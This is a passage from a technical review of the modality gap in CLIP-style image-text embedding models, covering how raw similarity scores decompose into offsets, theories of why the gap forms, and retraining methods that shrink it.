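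A small gap also does not guarantee that matched images and captions lie close together. The average squared distance between matched vectors is the squared gap plus the average squared distance that remains after subtracting each modality's mean. For the COCO figures above, the total is about 1.39, and the gap contributes 0.67, or just under half. *CLIPPO* (2022), which presents a model that processes text as an image, reports a more extreme case, where matched vectors were on average more than 0.5 apart even when the gap was below 0.1. For unit vectors, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875.

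Some researchers measure the gap by the average cosine of matched pairs, which makes this confusion more likely. *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) does so when comparing a standard CLIP model with one that shares most of its parameters between the two encoders. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, sharing parameters raised the average matched cosine from 0.40 to 0.54, but classification accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.9 percent.

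### The four parts of a raw score

The means can also be used to split up individual scores. Write each embedding as its modality's mean plus a remainder, $v = \bar v + \tilde v$ and $t = \bar t + \tilde t$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$v\cdot t = \underbrace{\bar v\cdot\bar t}_{\text{common offset}} + \underbrace{\tilde v\cdot\bar t}_{\text{image offset}} + \underbrace{\bar v\cdot\tilde t}_{\text{caption offset}} + \underbrace{\tilde v\cdot\tilde t}_{\text{interaction}}$$

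The common offset is the average of all scores in the table. The image offset is an image's average score over all captions minus the common offset, and the caption offset is a caption's average score over all images minus the common offset. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting all three offsets, and it is the only part that depends on the specific pairing of image and caption. Calculating all four requires only the full table of scores, not the embeddings.

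Two pairs can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose the common offset is 0.18 and two pairs both score 0.30. The first adds an image offset of 0.01, a caption offset of −0.01 and an interaction of 0.12 to the common offset. The second adds an image offset of 0.05, a caption offset of 0.04 and an interaction of only 0.03. The second pair's image scores well with most captions, and its caption scores well with most images, so there is much less evidence that they belong together.

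How much the offsets matter depends on the comparison.

| Use of the score | Parts that affect the result |
|---|---|
| Ranking captions for one image | Caption offset and interaction |
| Ranking images for one caption | Image offset and interaction |
| Comparing two pairs with different images and different captions | Image offset, caption offset and interaction |
| Comparing one pair with a fixed threshold | All four |

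The size of the gap directly affects only the common offset, in the last row. The image and caption offsets depend on the directions of the two means, so they can distort rankings even when the gap is small.

The parts of the score other than the interaction can also reflect how well images and captions match. Even if every logit were exactly the PMI plus a constant, images would have different average scores. An image that fits a few captions very well and is nearly incompatible with the rest has a lower average PMI than one that fits many captions moderately. Subtracting these averages would then change a correct ranking. The four parts also depend on the collection used to calculate the means, so the same photograph can have a positive offset among street scenes and a negative one among product photographs.

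### Moving all the text vectors

A simple way to remove the gap is to add $G$ to every text vector, which moves the text mean onto the image mean. The new score is

$$v\cdot(t+G) = v\cdot t + v\cdot G$$

The added term depends on the image but not on the caption, so it doesn't affect how captions rank for a given image. It can change how images rank for a given caption, because it differs between images. Suppose two images score 0.30 and 0.29 with a caption, and their added terms are 0.30 and 0.36. Their new scores are 0.60 and 0.65, so the second image now ranks first.

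With the illustrative averages above, the mean gain is 0.52 − 0.18 = 0.34. A threshold of 0.28 that used to separate most correct captions from incorrect ones would now accept nearly every caption.

The shifted text vectors no longer all have length one. To get cosines again, the user must divide each caption's scores by the length of its shifted vector, which can reorder the captions. If a caption's shifted vector has length 1.05, a score of 0.64 becomes 0.61. At a temperature of 0.01, this lowers the logit by three nats.

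Shifting the image vectors has the opposite effect on rankings, because the added term then depends on the caption. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a correction that moves both sets at once. It subtracts $\alpha G$ from every image vector and adds $\alpha G$ to every text vector, so the score before renormalising is

$$v\cdot t + \alpha\,v\cdot G - \alpha\,G\cdot t - \alpha^2\|G\|^2$$

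Only the first and third terms affect the order of captions for one image. The third raises captions with a low $G\cdot t$ relative to the others, and does so for every image. To test whether this bias remained after renormalising, Sato and colleagues used ViT-B/32 to classify images from ten datasets, with $\alpha = 0.5$, which moves both means to their midpoint. The classes whose scores this term raises did receive more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Subtracting the bias from each class's score spread the predictions more evenly and, on most datasets, recovered part of the accuracy lost to the shift.

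The average score after the gap closes depends on where the means meet. In the running example, before renormalising, the average is 0.52 if the text mean is moved onto the image mean and 0.35 if the means meet halfway. It is zero if the user centres the vectors by subtracting each modality's mean, because both means are then zero.

Centring removes all three offsets and leaves only the interaction, so it can change rankings in both directions. Renormalising afterwards also changes the scale. If the average cosine within each modality was 0.52, the centred vectors have an average squared length of 0.48. Dividing by their lengths roughly doubles the difference between matched and mismatched scores, from 0.12 to about 0.25, so a difference of 0.01 no longer corresponds to one nat.

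### Image-text and text-text cosines on one scale

If a search engine ranked photographs and written documents together by their cosine with the user's text query, the typical irrelevant text in the running example would rank above the correct image. The query would have an average cosine of 0.52 with unrelated texts and only 0.30 with the right photograph.

In *The What and Why of Text-Image Modality Gap in CLIP Models* (2024), Wang and Martens used Jina CLIP to embed 1,000 images from Flickr8k, each with five captions. With few exceptions, two captions of the same image were much closer to each other than either was to the image. *SuS-X* (2022) found that CLIP's within-modality cosines had a higher mean and a larger variance than its image-text cosines, so subtracting a constant from one kind would not put both on the same scale.

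Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, showed how much this can harm search results. They replaced some of the documents in a text search task with screenshots of the same text, then measured the quality of the first ten results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.22 with only text documents and 0.36 with only screenshots. With 99 percent screenshots it scored 0.02, because the few remaining text documents ranked highest whether they were relevant or not. CLIP could evidently match queries to screenshots, but its text-to-text and text-to-image cosines were not comparable. Giving every screenshot a score of zero produced nearly the same curve of NDCG@10 against the share of screenshots.

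Centring largely solved the problem. In a more realistic test that mixed images, texts and combined documents from COCO, it raised NDCG@10 for a SigLIP model from 0.327 to 0.696. Li and colleagues subtracted one mean from text queries and another from text documents, since queries are usually shorter, and used a third mean for a dataset with especially short queries. The offset therefore depends on both the modality and the kind of text. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) reports even better results from rotating the embeddings into closer alignment before centring them, which suggests that the two sets of vectors differ in more than their means.

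Image-text and text-text cosines can shift relative to each other without changing the contrastive loss. Suppose we give every embedding one extra coordinate, $a$ for images and $-a$ for texts, and shrink the other coordinates to keep its length at one. With $a^2 = 0.1$, an image-text cosine $s$ becomes $0.9s - 0.1$, while a text-text cosine $w$ becomes $0.9w + 0.1$. Differences between image-text scores shrink by 10%, and lowering the temperature by 10% keeps the loss exactly the same. However, a matched pair that scored 0.30 now scores 0.17, and two captions that scored 0.52 now score about 0.57.

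Researchers disagree about whether within-modality cosines are reliable even when compared only with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that they are not, because the loss compares only images with texts, so two captions at the same distance from an image could lie close together or far apart. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this argument is based on only one image or text at a time. In a space of $d$ dimensions, an image's cosines with $d$ independent text vectors determine its position, and hence its cosine with every other image.

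The reply is convincing about structure, but it takes the exact image-text scores as given. The loss does not fix the level of these scores, so the extra coordinate can change it. The coordinate also changes every text-text cosine by the same formula, which preserves their order but shifts their level relative to image-text scores. Ranking images against images can therefore work well even though the values are not comparable with image-text scores.

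Herzog and Wang's measurements support this reading. They compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, whose training adds an objective for images alone. On ImageNet, the two models had almost identical cosine distributions, with image-image cosines well above image-text cosines in both. If training only on image-text pairs caused the high image-image cosines, the added objective should have changed them. Metrics that combine same-modality and cross-modality cosines therefore combine values with different offsets and spreads. RefCLIPScore is one such metric, because it compares a caption with both the image and human reference captions.

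## Why image and text embeddings stay apart, and what closing the gap does to scores

CLIP's loss depends only on differences between scores, so a model can reach the same loss with its images and texts far apart or in the same place. A construction that Bangachev and colleagues use for the sigmoid loss makes this concrete. Give every embedding two extra coordinates. The first has the value $\phi$ for images and texts alike, and the second has the value $\psi$ for images and $-\psi$ for texts. The other coordinates shrink so that the vector keeps its length of one. If $s$ is the cosine that the other coordinates give on their own, the new score is

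$$(1-\phi^2-\psi^2)\,s + \phi^2 - \psi^2$$

If the other coordinates average to zero, the gap is $2\psi$. The illustrative averages used earlier (0.52 within each modality and 0.18 between images and captions) correspond to $\phi^2 = 0.35$ and $\psi^2 = 0.17$, which gives a gap of 0.82. Changing the sign of the second coordinate for all texts closes the gap and raises every score by 0.34, but leaves every softmax in CLIP's loss unchanged.

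So the loss formula does not explain why trained models have a gap. The cause must lie in the initialization, the path training takes, the data, or the limits of the encoders, and researchers have proposed each of these.

### Two cones at the start

Liang and colleagues found the gap in models that had not been trained. A network with random weights maps all its inputs to nearly the same direction. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine between pairs of embeddings is 0.99, and the same effect appears when the inputs are random noise. The nonlinear functions between layers cause this clustering. Simple networks without them showed little clustering, while the average cosine rose quickly with depth in networks that had them. Liang and colleagues also proved that a wide random layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, very probably reduces the angle between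 two vectors unless they are already close.

The direction of this narrow cone depends on the random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised one model 25 times, the embeddings of the same data lay in 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders start with different weights, so their embeddings start in different cones.

To test how much initialisation affects the gap, Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. With ordinary initialisation, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. For the other model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which left a gap of 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75.

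Training therefore opens a gap where there was almost none, but the starting point still strongly affects its final size. If the average cosines within each modality were equal in the two models, their average image-text scores would differ by 0.57, even though both models learned from the same data with the same loss. The actual difference also depends on how tightly each modality clusters.

### Ranking errors at a low temperature

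Liang and colleagues then tested whether a gap lowers the loss in a fully trained CLIP model. They moved the embeddings of 5,000 COCO pairs towards each other step by step, scaled them back to length one, and computed the loss in batches of 50. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at CLIP's own gap of 0.82. At higher temperatures this minimum faded, and closing the gap lowered the loss. Similarly, fine-tuning on COCO closed or greatly reduced the gap at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, but not at low temperatures.

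The shift experiment changes more than the common offset, so its result need not contradict the sign change described above, which removes the gap without making anything worse. In terms of the two extra coordinates, moving both groups to their midpoint sets $\psi$ to zero, and scaling the vectors back to length one then stretches everything else. Differences between scores grow by about 20 percent, which at a fixed temperature has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

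Whether larger differences raise or lower the loss depends on the model's ranking errors. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, work this out for very low temperatures. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss for image $i$ approaches

$$\frac{\max_j\,(v_i\cdot t_j) - v_i\cdot t_i}{\tau}$$

The numerator is zero if the right caption scores highest. Otherwise, it is the highest-scoring wrong caption's lead over the right one. If a model cannot avoid some errors, it can reduce the numerator for them by moving all of an image's scores towards their mean, which shrinks that lead without changing the order of the captions.

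A small example shows why the temperature matters. Two images each have one right and one wrong caption. The right caption scores 0.02 below the wrong one for the first image and 0.12 above it for the second. The table gives the sum of the two image-to-text losses.

| Differences between scores | Loss at temperature 0.01 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Unchanged | 2.13 | 1.06 |
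| 20 percent larger | 2.49 | 1.03 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the error on the first image makes up nearly all of the loss, and narrowing the range of scores reduces that loss. At 0.1, the second image still contributes a substantial loss, so widening the range helps. This matches the pattern in the shift experiment and probably explains much of it. A simulation by Liang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They placed six image-text pairs on a sphere, with two images each closer to the other's text than to their own. At a low temperature, closing the gap raised the loss, but not after they removed the two errors.

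### Two encoders with identical weights

Mager and colleagues also ran an experiment that removes most of the commonly suspected causes of the gap. They trained two small Vision Transformers on images of handwritten digits. Each matched pair was two versions of the same image, altered by random rotation, cropping, brightness and contrast changes, and added noise. The two encoders had the same architecture and the same initial weights, but did not share weights during training. There was therefore only one modality, no initial gap, and no systematic difference in information between the two sides.

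They repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1. At 0.01, the means of the two encoders' embeddings ended up 0.75 apart. The distance fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed roughly constant above that. A linear classifier guessing which encoder had produced an embedding was right 100 percent of the time at low temperatures and about 50 percent of the time, or chance, at high ones. Its accuracy dropped abruptly at a temperature of about 0.09.

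The scores changed with the gap. At high temperatures, matched pairs scored close to 1, and mismatched pairs ranged from −1 to 1 with an average near zero. At low temperatures, matched pairs scored far below 1, mismatched pairs scored far above zero, and all the scores fell in a narrow range. CLIP's scores show this same low-temperature pattern, which appeared here without any text. The embeddings were still useful despite the narrow range, as a linear classifier recognised the digit in 92.2 percent of cases at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 97.2 percent at a temperature of 1.

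The experiment shows convincingly that a low temperature is enough to produce a gap between two independent encoders. The accompanying theory explains the narrow range of scores better than it explains the gap. Mager and colleagues argue that if the scores fall in a narrow range around a mean below 1, all the texts lie in a tight cluster away from the image. But the loss does not fix that mean. The images and texts could form tight clusters in the same place, with all scores near 1, and the differences between scores would be just as small. In the notation above, a large $\phi$ narrows the scores as effectively as a large $\psi$. Mager and colleagues' alternative loss, described below, produces something like this on the digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the matched scores are close to 1 and the gap nearly disappears.

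Something must therefore push the groups to opposite sides. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, look for it in the course of training. They analyse a simplified model in which all images share one coordinate with the value $\gamma$ and all texts have $-\gamma$ there. Score differences are then proportional to

$$\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\tau}$$

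Early in training, most pairs are in the wrong order, so smaller differences lower the loss and $\gamma$ grows. Later, when the right pairs score highest, larger differences lower the loss, and either closing the gap or lowering the temperature can produce them. Yaras and colleagues show that they come increasingly from lowering the temperature. Under their assumptions, the gap cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is the training time. Going from 10,000 to 100 million steps would at best cut that bound to a quarter. When they trained a CLIP model on 2,048 COCO pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap followed this curve closely after the first 100 steps.

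The model predicts the direction of change better than the amount. Its fixed relation between gap and temperature implies that $\gamma$ shrinks about fiftyfold when the temperature falls from 0.07 to 0.01, as it did in CLIP. CLIP's gap of 0.82 is far larger than this relation predicts. Real encoders do not have a single adjustable number $\gamma$, and the bound assumes that the temperature can keep falling, whereas CLIP's stopped at a minimum that OpenAI had set.

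### High dimensions and ideal solutions

A gap can also appear when training ends with no ranking errors, although it may be very small. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained on 2,048 COCO images, each paired with itself. They aligned the two encoders' embeddings to remove any initial gap, then trained until the loss was practically zero. A linear classifier could then tell the two encoders' embeddings apart perfectly, although their means were only 0.06 apart. Perfect separation requires only a small, consistent difference in one direction, so this result supports the claim that contrastive training separates the encoders' embeddings, but not that it always produces a gap as wide as CLIP's.

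Fahim and colleagues proposed the name "contrastive gap" and linked it to embeddings filling high-dimensional spaces poorly. In three dimensions, training on 1,000 real image-text pairs closed the gap, and the points spread over the whole sphere. They also fine-tuned CLIP with new final layers of different sizes. The gap on COCO was 0.10 with 32 dimensions, 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128. The new layers started from random weights and trained for only nine passes over the data, so the models with more dimensions may have been further from convergence.

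In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) analyse an ideal case with unlimited data and encoders that can produce any arrangement of vectors. They prove that the loss is lowest when every image has the same vector as its caption and the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Matched pairs would then score 1, and the average score would be 0. Even if each modality has to stay in a cone of fixed width, the loss is lowest when the centres of the two cones coincide, so on this analysis cones do not cause the gap.

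A gap remains when the embeddings of each modality are confined to their own hyperplane, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the full space. The angle between the centres of the image and text embeddings then converges to the smallest angle the two hyperplanes can have. Yi and colleagues find signs of this "dimension collapse" in CLIP ViT-B/32. Its COCO embeddings leave some of the 512 dimensions unused, and the image and caption embeddings occupy subspaces that only partly overlap.

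This theory yields a prediction for individual scores. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two centres, and let $\theta$ be the angle between an item and the centre of its modality, which the theory assumes is the same for an image and its caption. A matched pair then scores

$$\cos^2\theta\,\cos\varphi + \sin^2\theta$$

A pair close to the centres scores $\cos\varphi$, and more unusual pairs score closer to 1 even though they match equally well. The running averages for COCO correspond to a typical $\cos^2\theta$ of 0.52 and a $\cos\varphi$ of about 0.35, so the average matched pair should score about 0.66, but the observed value is about 0.30. Separate hyperplanes could therefore account for only part of the distance between matched vectors. The theory also takes the collapse as given, so it attributes the gap to the encoders using different subspaces without explaining why they do.

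Bangachev and colleagues prove that a flat boundary can separate the images from nearly all the texts even when the arrangement is not ideal. Their result applies when the embeddings have d dimensions, there are at least d + 2 pairs, all matched pairs have positive scores, and all mismatched pairs have negative scores. Some flat boundary through the origin then has all the images on one side and all but at most d of the texts on the other. With billions of pairs and about a thousand dimensions, the exceptions are a tiny fraction of the texts. A model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still have separate regions for images and texts.

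Released models do not satisfy the theorem's condition, though. CLIP's mismatched COCO pairs score well above zero on average, and in all eight SigLIP models from the ImageNet test described earlier, more than 5 percent of mismatched pairs have positive scores. Those eight models still separate images and texts perfectly, so the condition is sufficient for separation but not necessary.

### Captions with less information than images

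Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap mainly to the data. A caption usually mentions the most obvious objects in a photograph and leaves out most of the rest. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it cannot select the details that the caption mentions. The same picture could be captioned "a dog on a beach" or "a wet terrier with a red collar", and no single image vector can be the best match for both captions and for nothing else. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the gap is a by-product of how the model handles this uncertainty.

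To test this, they created images of digits with controlled attributes such as colour, size and thickness. They kept the images the same but varied whether the captions listed all the attributes or only some. They also trained CLIP models on about 12 million web images with altered captions. They concluded that an imbalance of information drives the gap. A gap also appeared when they started training without one. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' experiment with corrected initialisation, but not with the idea that initial cones are the main cause.

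If this explanation is right, more detailed captions should bring matched images and texts closer together, and score levels should differ between collections whose captions differ in detail. The PMI calculation already gives a reason to expect lower ideal scores for pairs with vague captions. Schrodi and colleagues' argument is instead about how all the vectors are arranged, and therefore also about the common offset.

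The explanations for the gap are more compatible than the papers' claims about a "main" or "true" cause suggest. Unequal information and noisy data make some ranking errors unavoidable. At a low temperature, these errors add a lot to the loss, and a narrow range of scores reduces that amount. Separate encoders can produce this narrow range with image and text vectors on opposite sides of the space, and both the vectors' initial positions and the errors early in training push them toward this arrangement. CLIP's loss has no term that directly brings the means of the two groups back together.

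This account also reconciles two results that seem opposed. Yi and colleagues' ideal encoders can gain from closing the gap because they make no errors. The trained CLIP model in Liang and colleagues' experiment does make errors, and shifting its embeddings to close the gap increases the loss those errors cause. The final gap was 0.06 in Fahim and colleagues' experiment with identical images and 0.75 in Mager and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits. These results fit the same pattern, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

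Claims that the gap has a single cause conflict with each other. Fahim et al. and Mager et al. produced separated embeddings without different modalities, initial cones or unequal information, so none of these is necessary for a gap. Each can still affect the size of the gap and, through it, the level of the scores.

### Retraining CLIP with a smaller gap

Researchers can change the loss to penalize the gap. Fahim and colleagues added terms that pull matched vectors together and spread each modality's vectors evenly over the sphere. In their 128-dimensional version of CLIP, fine-tuning with these terms left a gap of 0.08 on COCO, compared with 0.66 for the standard loss. The correct caption ranked first for 26 percent of images, down from 28 percent. Accuracy rose from 13 to 14 percent on ImageNet and from 42 to 48 percent on Caltech-101, a collection of about a hundred object categories.

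Mager and colleagues make a simpler change, called xNCE. Before computing the table of scores, they swap the image and text embeddings within a few pairs in the batch. The matched scores on the diagonal stay the same, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on order. But some of the other cells now compare images with images or captions with captions, instead of images with captions. With a batch of 576 pairs and 1 percent swapped, almost every row has five images among its wrong candidates. In the running example, the right caption scores 0.30 and an unrelated image 0.52, so at a temperature of 0.02 the loss for such a row would be more than 12 nats. The quickest way to reduce that loss is to bring the image and text embeddings together, and in Mager and colleagues' experiments the gap closed almost at once.

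They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO with several losses. The results below show the gap, the share of COCO images for which the right caption ranked first, and accuracy on ImageNet without further training.

| Loss | Gap | Right caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learned temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
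| Standard with Fahim and colleagues' added terms | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1 percent exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 5 percent exchanged | 0.08 | 75.7% | 50.7% |
| xNCE, 50 percent exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

With 1 percent exchanged, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, retrieval stayed the same and ImageNet accuracy rose by about two points. Raising the temperature closed the gap further but ruined both retrieval and ImageNet accuracy. The size of the gap evidently does not determine how well a model works, since the two models with a gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, and among the xNCE models accuracy falls as the gap shrinks.

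The two-point gain is also hard to attribute to the gap. Mager and colleagues started the xNCE models at a temperature of 0.02, chosen after trying several values, and the standard model at 0.01. All six models had also lost some general ability through fine-tuning on COCO. For comparison, Yi and colleagues measured 63.3 percent on ImageNet for the unmodified ViT-B/32, which uses coarser image patches.

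Retrieval was practically unchanged, but matched scores rose by at least 0.28. The reported distance between matched vectors fell from 1.38 with the standard loss to 0.83 with 1 percent exchanged. If these are plain distances, as Mager and colleagues define them, the typical matched cosine rose from about 0.05 to 0.66. If they are squared distances, as in Fahim and colleagues' version of the measure, it rose from 0.31 to 0.59.

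*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* explains that retrieval requires a matched pair to score higher than its rivals, but not to have a cosine near 1. The paper argues that a smaller gap improves how groups of related items are arranged. Mager and colleagues' measurements partly support this. They trained linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object from the image embeddings and measured average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. It was 18.2 with the standard loss, 17.9 with 1 percent exchanged and 28.9 with 50 percent exchanged. With the standard loss at a temperature of 0.70, it was 70.5. The high temperature made the kinds of object much easier to separate, but it also made the right caption much harder to find. Fahim and colleagues' added terms raised average precision to 60.0 at a low temperature, with retrieval about as good as with the standard loss. That model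 and the one with 1 percent exchanged both have a gap of 0.12, so the size of the gap alone does not explain the improvement.

Temperature is also central to Yaras and colleagues' remedies. They schedule it during training, or exchange features between the modalities, much as xNCE does. In their experiments, reducing the gap improved retrieval and had a smaller effect on classification. Mager and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with retrieval unchanged and classification varying widely. Differences in training data and temperature could explain this, but one can't expect a consistent benefit from a smaller gap alone.

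Eslami and de Melo's AlignCLIP is trained from scratch, with parameters shared between the encoders and an added loss term that pushes apart embeddings of the same modality. Mager and colleagues cite it among the methods that improve retrieval and other uses. As reported earlier, sharing parameters alone raised the cosine similarity of matched pairs on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy, so the added term may matter more than the smaller gap.

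Comparisons between existing models are also inconclusive. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance. Model size and embedding size were more strongly associated with performance, and after accounting for such factors, smaller gaps went with better performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) varied the size of both encoders while training on the same 12 million pairs. The gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but classification accuracy did not steadily improve. Shifting the vectors after training is even less reliable. Sato and colleagues found that accuracy eventually fell as a shift closed the gap, whereas corrections that involve learning could preserve or improve accuracy.

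### Whether scores become comparable across domains

A single threshold works for street scenes, product photographs and medical images only if equally good matches receive similar scores in all three domains. Closing the gap does not guarantee this, because it only removes the difference between the overall means of the image and text embeddings. If the images of one domain lie on one side of the common mean and those of another lie on the opposite side, the overall gap can be zero while each domain keeps its own offset.

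Fahim and colleagues' results show that closing the gap on one dataset may not close it on others. After fine-tuning with their added loss terms, the gap was 0.08 on the COCO validation set, which resembles the fine-tuning data. On five image classification datasets, the same kind of model had an average gap of 0.53 between images and class names, compared with 0.71 for the standard loss. If score levels shifted in the same way, a threshold chosen on COCO would not have worked on those datasets.

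Direct evidence on comparability is scarce. The closest comes from continual learning, in which a model learns several sets of classes one after another and must then choose among all of them. *GR4CIL* (2026) reports that adapting CLIP to a task changes its score level, mainly by lowering the scores of mismatched pairs, and that different tasks end up with different gaps. This can make the model confuse classes from different tasks. Suppose right and wrong labels score 0.30 and 0.18 for one set of classes, and 0.17 and 0.05 for another. Each task works well on its own, but an image from the second set may score 0.18 with a wrong label from the first set and only 0.17 with its own label. To prevent this, both tasks would need the same score level, whether high or low.

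*Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) notes that earlier work has linked the gap to miscalibrated similarities between images and texts, and that the gap's practical impact is still disputed. No study appears to have retrained a model to close the gap and then tested whether equally good matches score the same in different domains. Such a test would need human grades for image-text pairs from several domains. Researchers could choose a threshold on one domain, apply it to the others, and compare the error rates of the standard and retrained models. Mager et al. and Fahim et al. instead measured retrieval within COCO and classification within one dataset at a time, where an offset common to the whole domain cancels out.

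## Why equally good matches score differently by image, caption and domain

Even with no modality gap, or with ideal scores, a model would score some correct captions higher than others. An ideal raw score equals the temperature times the pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant, and PMI depends on how common the caption is as well as how well it fits the image.

### A ceiling set by the caption's frequency

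A caption's PMI cannot exceed $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the caption's overall probability. Multiplying this limit by CLIP's temperature of 0.01 gives the most a caption's raw score can rise above the chance level, which is the score at which PMI is zero. The last column below lists this maximum rise.

| How often the caption occurs | Highest possible PMI (nats) | Highest rise above the chance level |
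|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 images | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 10,000 images | 9.2 | 0.092 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 images | 13.8 | 0.138 |

A common caption reaches its ceiling only if every image like the given one carries that caption. A rare caption can score higher even if few of those images carry it. Suppose a caption occurs once in a million images overall, but once in a thousand among images like this one. Its PMI is 6.9 nats, which puts it 0.069 above the chance level, higher than a 1-in-100 caption can get. A true generic caption such as "a dog" will therefore usually score below a true specific one. The ceilings in the first and last rows differ by 0.092, not much less than the 0.113 drop in scores when Waheed and An moved captions to the wrong photographs.

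Almost all full sentences are very rare in their exact wording, but a text encoder gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the frequency that matters is probably that of the whole group of similar texts. The same limit applies to images, with $-\ln p(x)$ in place of $-\ln p(y)$, so a common kind of scene probably has a lower ceiling than an unusual one.

Like any caption offset, the ceiling affects the ranking of captions for one image and comparisons between unrelated pairs, but not the ranking of images for one caption. Better training can't remove it, because the ideal scores already include it. The ceiling is useful for finding the most distinctive caption, since rare captions should then score higher, but it is a problem for checking whether captions are correct.

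### Common and unusual inputs in a trained model

Trained models also seem to embed common and unusual inputs differently. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) studied the vectors that ViT-B/32 produces for COCO images and captions before scaling them to length one. The vectors of each modality form a hollow shell around their mean. Image vectors lie at an average distance of 7.59 from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, and none lie near it. The spread is wider in some directions than in others, so each shell is an ellipsoid rather than a sphere.

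Neither shell is centred on the origin. The length of the mean vector is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for captions. A few coordinates with values far from zero cause most of this shift, and two of them are enough to tell every COCO image from every caption. If $r$ is the ratio of mean length to radius, the average cosine between two members of a thin shell is about $r^2/(1+r^2)$. That gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions. These match the averages Liang and colleagues reported, so their figures seem to hold for the vectors that CLIP compares.

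On a sphere centred on the origin, no position is closer to the other points on average than any other. On an off-centre shell, vectors that point in roughly the direction of the mean have high cosines with nearly everything. Levi and Gilboa call an item's average cosine with all the others in its modality its *conformity*:

$$C(v_j) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j, v_k)$$

Levi and Gilboa argue that training gives common themes high conformity. Images of common themes are most often counted as mismatches for captions that fit them. Placing these images close to the direction of the mean makes their scores more alike and reduces the penalty for ranking the wrong caption first. To test this, Levi and Gilboa moved the image shell towards the origin and away from it. Moving it towards the origin lowered the loss for pairs the model already ranked correctly and raised it for the others.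 The total loss was lowest near the shell's trained position.

This supports the idea that an off-centre shell helps with unavoidable errors, but the evidence that *common* inputs have high conformity is weaker. The paper reports a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and an item's cosine with the mean vector. That follows almost directly from the link between means and average cosines described earlier, and it doesn't measure how often anything appears in the training data. The evidence for a link to frequency comes from examples, such as high-conformity COCO images that show everyday scenes and low-conformity ones that show distinctive people or objects. The paper is inconsistent about ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Its main description identifies the high-conformity images as the plainer ones, but the note under the examples reverses this.

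Conformity also differs from an image's offset in the four-part breakdown of the score given earlier. Conformity compares images with images, whereas the offset comes from an image's average score over captions. The two are correlated only to the extent that the image mean and the text mean point in similar directions. Conformity can still reveal differences between groups that people want to compare. Levi and Gilboa found that it was highest in images from the generator GLIDE, lower in those from unCLIP, and lowest in real photographs. Captions from a system trained with CLIP scores as a reward had lower conformity than captions written by people. We would expect this from the frequency ceiling, since such a system earns more reward by avoiding common captions.

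### Images that score high with every text

Anomaly detection gives more direct evidence of image offsets. The task is to find images that belong to none of a set of "normal" classes. With CLIP, the obvious method is to compare each image with the names of the normal classes and flag those with low scores. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) examines why this goes wrong, using ViT-B/16 and CIFAR-10.

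Goodge and colleagues put each class name in the sentence "This is a photo of a ...". Images had cosines of around 0.25 with their own class name, while the class names had average cosines of around 0.75 with a dictionary of 1,850 ImageNet labels, nearly all of them unrelated. They call this the *text clustering effect*. The shared sentence probably accounts for some of it, because the COCO captions above average only 0.51, though with a different encoder.

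Image offsets matter more when text vectors cluster tightly. If the average cosine between texts is 0.75, their mean vector has a length of about 0.87, and subtracting it from each text vector leaves a remainder with a typical length of 0.5. A large part of an image's score with any label therefore comes from the image's dot product with the mean, which is the same for every label. When this dot product is high, the image scores relatively high with all labels, including wrong ones.

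To see whether this caused errors, Goodge and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their average similarity to the dictionary. Anomalies that passed as normal were concentrated among images with high average similarity, and normal images flagged as anomalies were concentrated among those with low average similarity. If image offsets didn't matter, the errors should have been spread fairly evenly. Because of this *similarity bias*, an image of the wrong class can pass when it scores high with text in general.

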